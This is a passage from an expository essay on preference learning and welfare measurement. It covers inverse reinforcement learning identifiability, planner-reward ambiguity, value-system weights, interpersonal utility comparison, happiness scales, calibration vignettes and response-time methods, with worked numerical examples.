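These are worst cases, and an analyst can reasonably rule out a preference for late buses. Rolland and colleagues, who let rewards depend only on the state and the action, give a rank condition for when every reward that fits two demonstrators also gives an optimal policy in a third environment. They tested it on a simulated grid where wind blows the demonstrator off course. Because nobody controls the wind, they could not have identified the reward from any number of demonstrators. But after observing four demonstrators, each with a different pattern of winds, they could plan optimally for other patterns. So we can sometimes predict what a person would want in new conditions without identifying their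 reward.

The model of the demonstrator may also be wrong. A mistaken noise level does little harm to the ranking of policies because it only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Skalse and Abate show that this is the only error about the demonstrator that is sure to leave the whole ranking intact. More errors are tolerable if we only want the best policy. In a closely related model, where demonstrators plan as if they would make no mistakes later, we can still find the best policy as long as the most common action in each state is the best one.

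A mistake about patience is more dangerous. Suppose the person who chooses the coast 73% of the time has γ = 0.9, but the analyst assumes γ = 0.5 and happens to choose the reward in the third row of the table. An assistant that plans with this reward and the correct γ would move the person to town and keep them there. People may not even have a single γ. Skalse and Abate cite many studies in which people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are impatient about short delays but more patient about long ones.

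### When we don't know how people plan

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows roughly how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption and describes a person as a pair of a reward function and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns any reward into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases and limitations. The analyst sees the person's behaviour but neither the reward function nor the planner.

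If we assume nothing about how a person plans, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner connects the two. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so does the opposite reward, −R, paired with a planner that treats every reward as its negative. Someone who keeps choosing the coast may love it and plan well, or hate it and plan as badly as possible. A version of this problem arose earlier with evaluators who give reversed answers. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the two pairs predict the same behaviour in all of them.

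When several theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the loving and hating explanations are about equally simple.

Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are useless. In one, the planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, and the reward is zero everywhere. In another, the person gets 1 unit for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises the immediate reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these two contain almost nothing more. A realistic explanation would also have to specify how forgetful, overconfident or easily swayed the person is in each situation,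 so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would be longer, although they don't prove this. The length of an explanation written as a program also depends on the programming language, and their result assumes a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

Yet people infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that we share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them, and they hope a small set would be enough to infer the rest from behaviour.

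I would expect some weak assumptions to go a long way.

If we assume only that people usually avoid severe pain when escape is easy, we can rule out a planner that always acts against the person's goals, just as one known answer was enough to identify reversed evaluators. But this assumption doesn't settle subtler cases, such as whether a smoker who says they want to quit is failing to act on a real wish or saying what others want to hear.

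People's assumptions also differ more than they seem to, and even the ones they share may be mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to the Allais paradox was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

An analyst cannot simply learn the assumptions needed to infer goals from actions by studying people's judgements of one another, because those judgements are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires a model of how people make them. If most observers call a colleague lazy, for example, they may be describing the colleague's preferences or expressing annoyance.

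Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have concluded that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. But we would have to know which variable represents that chance, and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled with what they represent.

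### Learning how different people weigh the same values

Most research on demonstrators with different values keeps a standard planner and restricts the rewards instead. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values for a given setting. They learn two things: a reward function for each value, which measures how well each action serves it, and a set of weights for each person, which they call the person's value system. The person's overall reward is the weighted sum

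r_i(s, a) = w_i1 r₁(s, a) + … + w_id r_d(s, a),

where d is the number of values. If the d reward functions are already known, each new demonstrator adds only d unknown weights instead of a whole reward function.

In the town and coast example, suppose there are two values: sea air, which adds 1 unit for each year that starts on the coast, and stability, which subtracts 1 unit for each move. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 for everyone, the person who chooses the coast 73% of the time from either place must have a weight of 2 on sea air and 0 on stability. Someone who moves to the coast 50% of the time and stays there 88% of the time must have weights of about 1.6 and 1. Each person's behaviour in a single environment is enough to identify their weights, even though the weights differ between people.

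The formula from Cao and colleagues shows that behaviour can't identify the weights if some combination of the values has the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)], because changing the weights by that combination leaves every choice unchanged. For example, suppose we added city life as a third value, worth 1 unit for each year that starts in town. City life and sea air would then always add up to 1, so the data would identify only the difference between their weights.

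Closely correlated values are hard to tell apart, just as correlated features are in comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran two simulated tests. In one, which simulated route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, correlations between the values made their weights harder to learn. In the other, which simulated a team of firefighters, the harder task was learning what each value means.

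Demonstrations alone can't establish which reward function represents safety and which represents speed. If we replaced the two with different mixtures of them and adjusted everyone's weights to match, each person's overall reward would stay the same. Linking each reward function to its name requires other data, such as people's judgments of which of two routes is safer. People may also disagree about what safety involves. If one cyclist thinks of traffic and another of dark streets, a model with a single reward function for safety will wrongly represent this as a difference in how much they care about safety.

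## Ratings, stated strength and comparison between people

Choices and actions don't provide a unit of utility that means the same for everyone. We need one to say which of two cyclists cares more about safety, or to add up the preferences of a population.

Suppose a library can open either later in the evenings or on Sundays. Ana picks evenings 88% of the time (log odds of 2), and Ben picks Sundays 73% of the time (log odds of 1). If both have precision β = 1, evenings are better by 0.5 units on average. If Ben's utilities are instead four times as large and his precision is a quarter as high, he makes exactly the same choices, but he values Sundays 4 units above evenings, so Sundays are better by 1 unit on average. Even unlimited choices from both of them couldn't show which average is right.

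We could ask Ana and Ben to rate how strongly they feel from 0 to 100. But we can only add up their ratings if 70 means the same to both of them, which is another assumption about a common unit.

### Three common units

Suppose there is a third option, closing the library, which Ana and Ben both like least. Ana's log odds of choosing evenings over closure are 8, and her log odds of choosing Sundays over closure are 6. Ben's are 1 and 2. Ana would pay $6 a month to have evenings instead of Sundays, and Ben would pay $10 a month to have Sundays instead of evenings.

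| Common unit | Ana's gain from evenings | Ben's gain from Sundays | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 2 | 1 | Evenings |
| Shared range (worst option 0, best option 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | Sundays |
| Money | $6 | $10 | Sundays |

Each choice of unit for comparing people involves an ethical judgement. If we treat everyone's answers as equally precise, two gaps in value count equally when people detect them equally reliably, so someone who answers in a hurry has less influence. If we instead scale everyone's values to the same range, a person who depends on the library gets the same weight as one who rarely visits. This scaling also depends on which options are on the list. If closure were removed from the list, Ana and Ben would each gain exactly 1 and the result would be a tie.

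Adding up amounts of money treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor, as Bhattacharya and Komarova (2022) point out in *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice*. If Ana is poorer than Ben and a dollar matters twice as much to her, her $6 counts for more than his $10. Using any other common good as the measure, such as the minutes of travel in the clinic example, has the same problem.

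The usual argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Aouad and colleagues state it, the theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility, that society's preferences do too, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

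Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the unit for comparing people's utilities, because choices between gambles don't fix the scale of each person's utility. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) observe in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that average utility and average willingness to pay both have the form that the theorem supports. The two measures can lead to different policy recommendations, and choosing between them requires further assumptions.

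### Why sums survive an unknown zero point

Choices also don't determine each person's zero point, but this doesn't affect which option has the higher total value. Suppose A values option x at 3 and y at 1, while B values x at 0 and y at 1.5. Adding 10 to both of B's values leaves B's choices unchanged and raises both totals by 10, so x still has the higher total.

| Option | A | B | Sum | Value to the worse-off person |
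|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| x, after adding 10 to B | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| y, after adding 10 to B | 1 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 1 |

The sum of the utilities is 0.5 higher for x both times. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person switches from y to x because it compares A's level of utility with B's. Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities together, also switches from y (1.5 against 0) to x (30 against 11.5).

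This is the reason for Shirali and colleagues' earlier result that only weighted sums will do. In their proof, a rule f turns the list r of everyone's utilities for an option into a score, and c is a list of constants, one for each person. If adding c never changes the ranking, the proof takes the difference between two scores to depend only on the differences in utility:

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁), for some function ψ.

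Setting c = −r₁ gives f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r). Substituting this back gives ψ(r + d) = ψ(r) + ψ(d) for any lists r and d. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums. A rule could also transform the sum, for example by taking its exponential, without changing the ranking.

The result allows any weights, including a rule that counts only B. It also assumes that everyone has the same choice curve, and so the same precision. If we multiply B's original utilities by 4 and divide B's precision by 4, the sum favours y by 7 to 3. When each person's scale can vary like this, the only weighted sums whose ranking never changes are those that count a single person. This is close to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out satisfactory ways of combining people's rankings. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* cites work from 1977 showing that the impossibility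 can be avoided if utilities are comparable between people.

### Measuring welfare in money

Money can supply a zero point as well as a unit. Bhattacharya and Komarova measure a person's welfare by the income that would leave them equally well off if the product weren't available. Suppose everyone has an income of $1,000 and private tuition costs $50. Someone's welfare is above $1,020 if they prefer tuition plus the remaining $950 to having $1,020 without tuition. They would face the same choice if their income were $1,020 and tuition cost $70. The share of people with welfare above $1,020 is therefore the share who would buy tuition at that income and price.

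Repeating this for other amounts gives the whole distribution of welfare, whatever form people's preferences take, if the data cover the necessary incomes and prices. But the measure treats two people with the same income and no tuition as equally well off, even if one of them is seriously ill. A government using this measure can choose how much extra weight to give people with low welfare. Using Indian survey data, Bhattacharya and Komarova found that the subsidies that maximised tuition use varied with income quite differently from those that maximised welfare.

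In Capéau and colleagues' measure, who counts as worse off can depend on the reference prices. Suppose Ana and Ben each own ten books and ten films. Ana finds a film half as good as a book, and Ben finds a book half as good as a film. If books cost $1 and films $3, Ana would need $15 to be as well off as she is now, enough for 15 books, while Ben would need $30, enough for 30 books. Ana therefore counts as worse off, but Ben would if the prices were swapped.

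Economists often judge a policy change by each person's compensating variation, the most money they could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. It is negative for people the change makes worse off. Suppose three residents would each give up $5 and two would each need $100 in compensation. The mean is −$37, but the median is +$5. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey defend the median partly because it doesn't require comparing how strongly people feel. In this example, though, ignoring strength of feeling lets three small gains outweigh two large losses.

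### Ratings with fixed cut-offs

Ratings can reveal more than choices if everyone uses the same cut-offs. Suppose people report whether a chatbot's response is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Fang and colleagues assume that the response's utility follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. If the cut-offs are τ₁ and τ₂, the share of ratings that clear each one is

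q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then r − τ₁ = sz₁ and r − τ₂ = sz₂, which gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + sz₁.

Suppose the cut-offs are 0 and 1, and 84% of ratings exceed the first and 50% exceed the second. The corresponding standard normal quantiles are z₁ ≈ 1 and z₂ = 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both about 1. The ratings identify both without any comparisons between responses.

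The calculation fails if cut-offs differ. A second group might have cut-offs of 1 and 3, and value the response at 3 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Its members would also clear the cut-offs 84% and 50% of the time. Their average utility is three times the first group's, but the ratings don't show this because their standards are stricter.

Differences in people's cut-offs can also look like disagreement about the response's value. Suppose everyone values the response at 1, but each person's two cut-offs differ from the average cut-offs by the same amount, which is normally distributed across people with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shares are again 84% and 50%.

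Fang and colleagues generated the labels in their experiments from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges, and applied the same two cut-offs throughout. The unit is therefore consistent, but it is the scoring model's unit and may not match how strongly people feel.

### Happiness scales

Economists have the same difficulty with surveys of happiness. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that even if everyone uses the same cut-offs, such surveys rarely identify which of two groups is happier on average, because people who choose "very happy" may be just above the cut-off or far above it.

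The following invented example again uses cut-offs of 0 and 1. The last two columns give each group's average happiness, first assuming that happiness is normally distributed within the group, then assuming that it is the exponential of that normal variable. Taking the exponential stretches out the top of the scale.

| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, normal | Average, exponential |
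|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0.81 | 2.54 |
| B | 17% | 49% | 34% | 0.70 | 2.63 |

Both versions fit the answers perfectly. Group A has fewer people in the lowest category and more in the highest, but group B is happier on average in the exponential version. This doesn't require extreme stretching. In the exponential version, average happiness is at the 60th percentile in group A and the 64th in group B, while average income in the United States is at the 74th.

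Without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, we can be sure that A is happier on average only if nobody in A chooses the lowest category, nobody in B chooses the highest, and at least as many people in A choose the highest as choose the middle one in B. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, an empirical appendix to the later article, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known results about happiness and found that none met these conditions. If we assume normal distributions instead, the ranking survives such stretching of the scale only if both groups have exactly the same variance.

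One of the nine results is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country but that nations don't seem to become happier as they get richer. If happiness is normally distributed, average happiness in the United States falls slightly as national income rises. If the distribution has a long enough lower tail, average happiness rises with national income, but the tail must be much longer for the relationship to be statistically significant.

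On a three-point scale, we can't tell whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With four or more categories, Bond and Lang could test whether groups use the same cut-offs, and they rejected equal cut-offs every time. The test assumes that happiness follows a normal distribution or a simple transformation of one, so a different distribution could also explain the rejections.

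These results show which reversals are possible but not how likely they are. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) used experiments to estimate how unevenly people use rating scales, then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. People's use of the scales was only mildly uneven, and the direction of effects rarely changed. But the relative size of effects was unreliable, which matters when weighing one group's gain against another's loss.

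### Vignettes and calibration questions

Researchers can look for differences in scale use by asking everyone to rate the same thing. With anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004, people read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate their well-being. If Ana rates a character's life at 80 and Ben rates it at 60, the analyst concludes that Ben gives lower ratings than Ana and adjusts Ben's rating of his own life upwards.

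This assumes that Ana and Ben imagine the same life and judge it by the standards they apply to themselves. But one may have more sympathy for the character, or fill in missing details from their own experience. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, therefore added visual calibration questions, such as asking people to rate how dark a circle is from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circles, so consistent differences in the ratings should come from how people use the scale.

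They found that a straight line describes each person's scale use well. Suppose the average person rates two circles at 20 and 80, while Ben rates them at 35 and 65. Ben's ratings fit the formula

Ben's rating = 25 + 0.5 × average person's rating.

If he rates his life satisfaction at 60, this corresponds to (60 − 25)/0.5 = 70 on the average person's scale. The 25 is how far he shifts his ratings, and the 0.5 is how much of the scale he uses.

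About 3,350 online workers differed considerably in how they used the rating scale, and they differed more within demographic groups than between them. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the relationships between life satisfaction and demographic attributes, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Adjusting for both scale use and random errors more than halved the estimated inequality in well-being. The adjustment also brought people's 0-to-100 ratings of their own height closer to the heights they reported in ordinary units, which supports the method.

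With only a few calibration questions, estimates for one person are biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues mainly adjust averages, variances and correlations. They also estimate that only about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to different kinds of question. Someone may rate circles like everyone else but reserve high ratings of life satisfaction for perfect lives. Vignettes about life satisfaction could detect this, but they have the problems with imagination and sympathy. Neither method can show that the best life Ana can imagine would feel as good to her as the best life Ben can imagine would to him.

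### Response times

People usually answer faster when they feel strongly. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) uses response times to learn how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B say they are happy, and the rest say they are unhappy. If, at every time limit, a larger share of A than of B has answered "happy" and a smaller share has answered "unhappy", then A is happier on average. If B has more very quick "happy" answers, it may contain more extremely happy people, and the overall comparison may be unclear.

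The basic method assumes that everyone has the same cut-off between happy and unhappy, and the same relationship between strength of feeling and response speed. The second assumption can be relaxed to allow for random variation in speed. Liu and Netzer also adjusted for each person's general speed, using the time that person took to report their marital status.

In their survey of about 8,000 people, those who later chose a more extreme version of their answer had answered faster on average the first time. This held in all 28 comparisons, and 25 were significant at the 1% level. With two possible answers, response times were enough to rank the averages for every pair of groups tested on attitudes to risk and on satisfaction with work and social life. They were enough for some pairs on overall happiness, but often not on patience. With three possible answers, they were never enough, because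 someone in the middle category moves closer to one cut-off as they move away from the other.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimates average utility from one timed choice per anonymous evaluator. It uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decision-making in psychology. Evidence for the first option over the second builds up with random fluctuations at an average rate v, the first option's utility minus the second's. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches +b before −b, and the second if it reaches −b first. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), so the boundary b determines precision.

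Choices depend only on the product bv, but the average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Someone with v = 1 and b = 1 and someone with v = 0.5 and b = 2 both choose option a 88% of the time, but the second person takes four times as long on average, so response times distinguish a weak preference from a hasty answer.

The method scores each choice +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. Very fast choices get the largest weights. If everyone has the same boundary, the average equals the true average utility difference with unlimited data, however much preferences vary. The boundary can also be estimated from the data, because very fast choices are more common when it is low.

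If boundaries vary between people, the estimated boundary converges to the lowest one in the population, so the least cautious evaluators determine the weights for everyone. Estimating a separate boundary for each group helps only if people within a group are equally cautious. The method can correct for reading time if it is constant, but not yet if it varies randomly between people, as it would for chatbot responses.

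Even with a separate boundary for each person, people's utilities would share a common unit only by assumption, because the model sets the noise in everyone's evidence to 1. Doubling one person's utilities, boundary and noise together would change neither their choices nor their response times. If Ben's evidence is twice as noisy as Ana's, the method gives his preferences half the weight they should have relative to hers.

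The paper tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimated direction of the average taste weights was within about 4° of the benchmark, compared with 6° to 7° for the standard method. The benchmark was the average of weights fitted separately to each person's choices, assuming everyone chose with equal precision, so the test doesn't check whether people's utilities share a unit.

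### Stated probabilities

A survey can also ask people how likely they would be to choose an option, from 0% to 100%. If a group of students were all undecided between private-sector and public-sector jobs, each would answer 50%, but if the group were evenly divided, half would answer 0% and half 100%. One answer per person can therefore distinguish the two groups. Someone may be undecided because the question leaves out details, such as the commute, that they would know before making a real choice.

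*Just Ask Them Twice* (Méango and Girsberger, 2025) shows how to convert these probabilities into amounts of money. The survey randomly varies the pay in each question. Suppose 60% of students state at least a 50% chance of choosing the private job when pay is equal, but only 35% do when the public job pays $200 a month more. Then for 25% of students, the extra public pay that would make them equally likely to choose either job is between $0 and $200 a month.

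Varying the pay further gives the whole distribution of these amounts, even if each student answers only once. Using a different probability, such as 90%, shows how uncertain students are about what the private job is worth to them. Unlike earlier methods, Méango and Girsberger's doesn't assume a particular distribution for this uncertainty.

To learn how the value of a job feature varies between people, a survey has to ask each person about jobs with and without it. Suppose half the students value a private job at $0 more than a public one and half at $200 more. When the private job has flexible hours, half value it at $100 more and half at $300 more. Flexible hours may be worth $100 to everyone, or they may be worth $300 to the students who started at $0 and −$100 to those who started at $200. Answers from separate samples fit both explanations, but asking the same students both questions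 distinguishes them. Some earlier surveys asked each person 16 to 42 questions to estimate how such values are distributed.

Méango and Girsberger surveyed high-ability students in Côte d'Ivoire and found that they disagreed widely about private and public jobs. At equal pay, the 10% of students who most favored the private sector valued a private job above a public one by at least 60% of the average public wage they expected. The 10% who least favored it valued a private job below a public one by at least 69% of that wage. These estimates depend on students predicting their own choices well. They also don't show whether a student who would give up $100 for a private job cares more about it than one who would give up $50, because the first may have more money.
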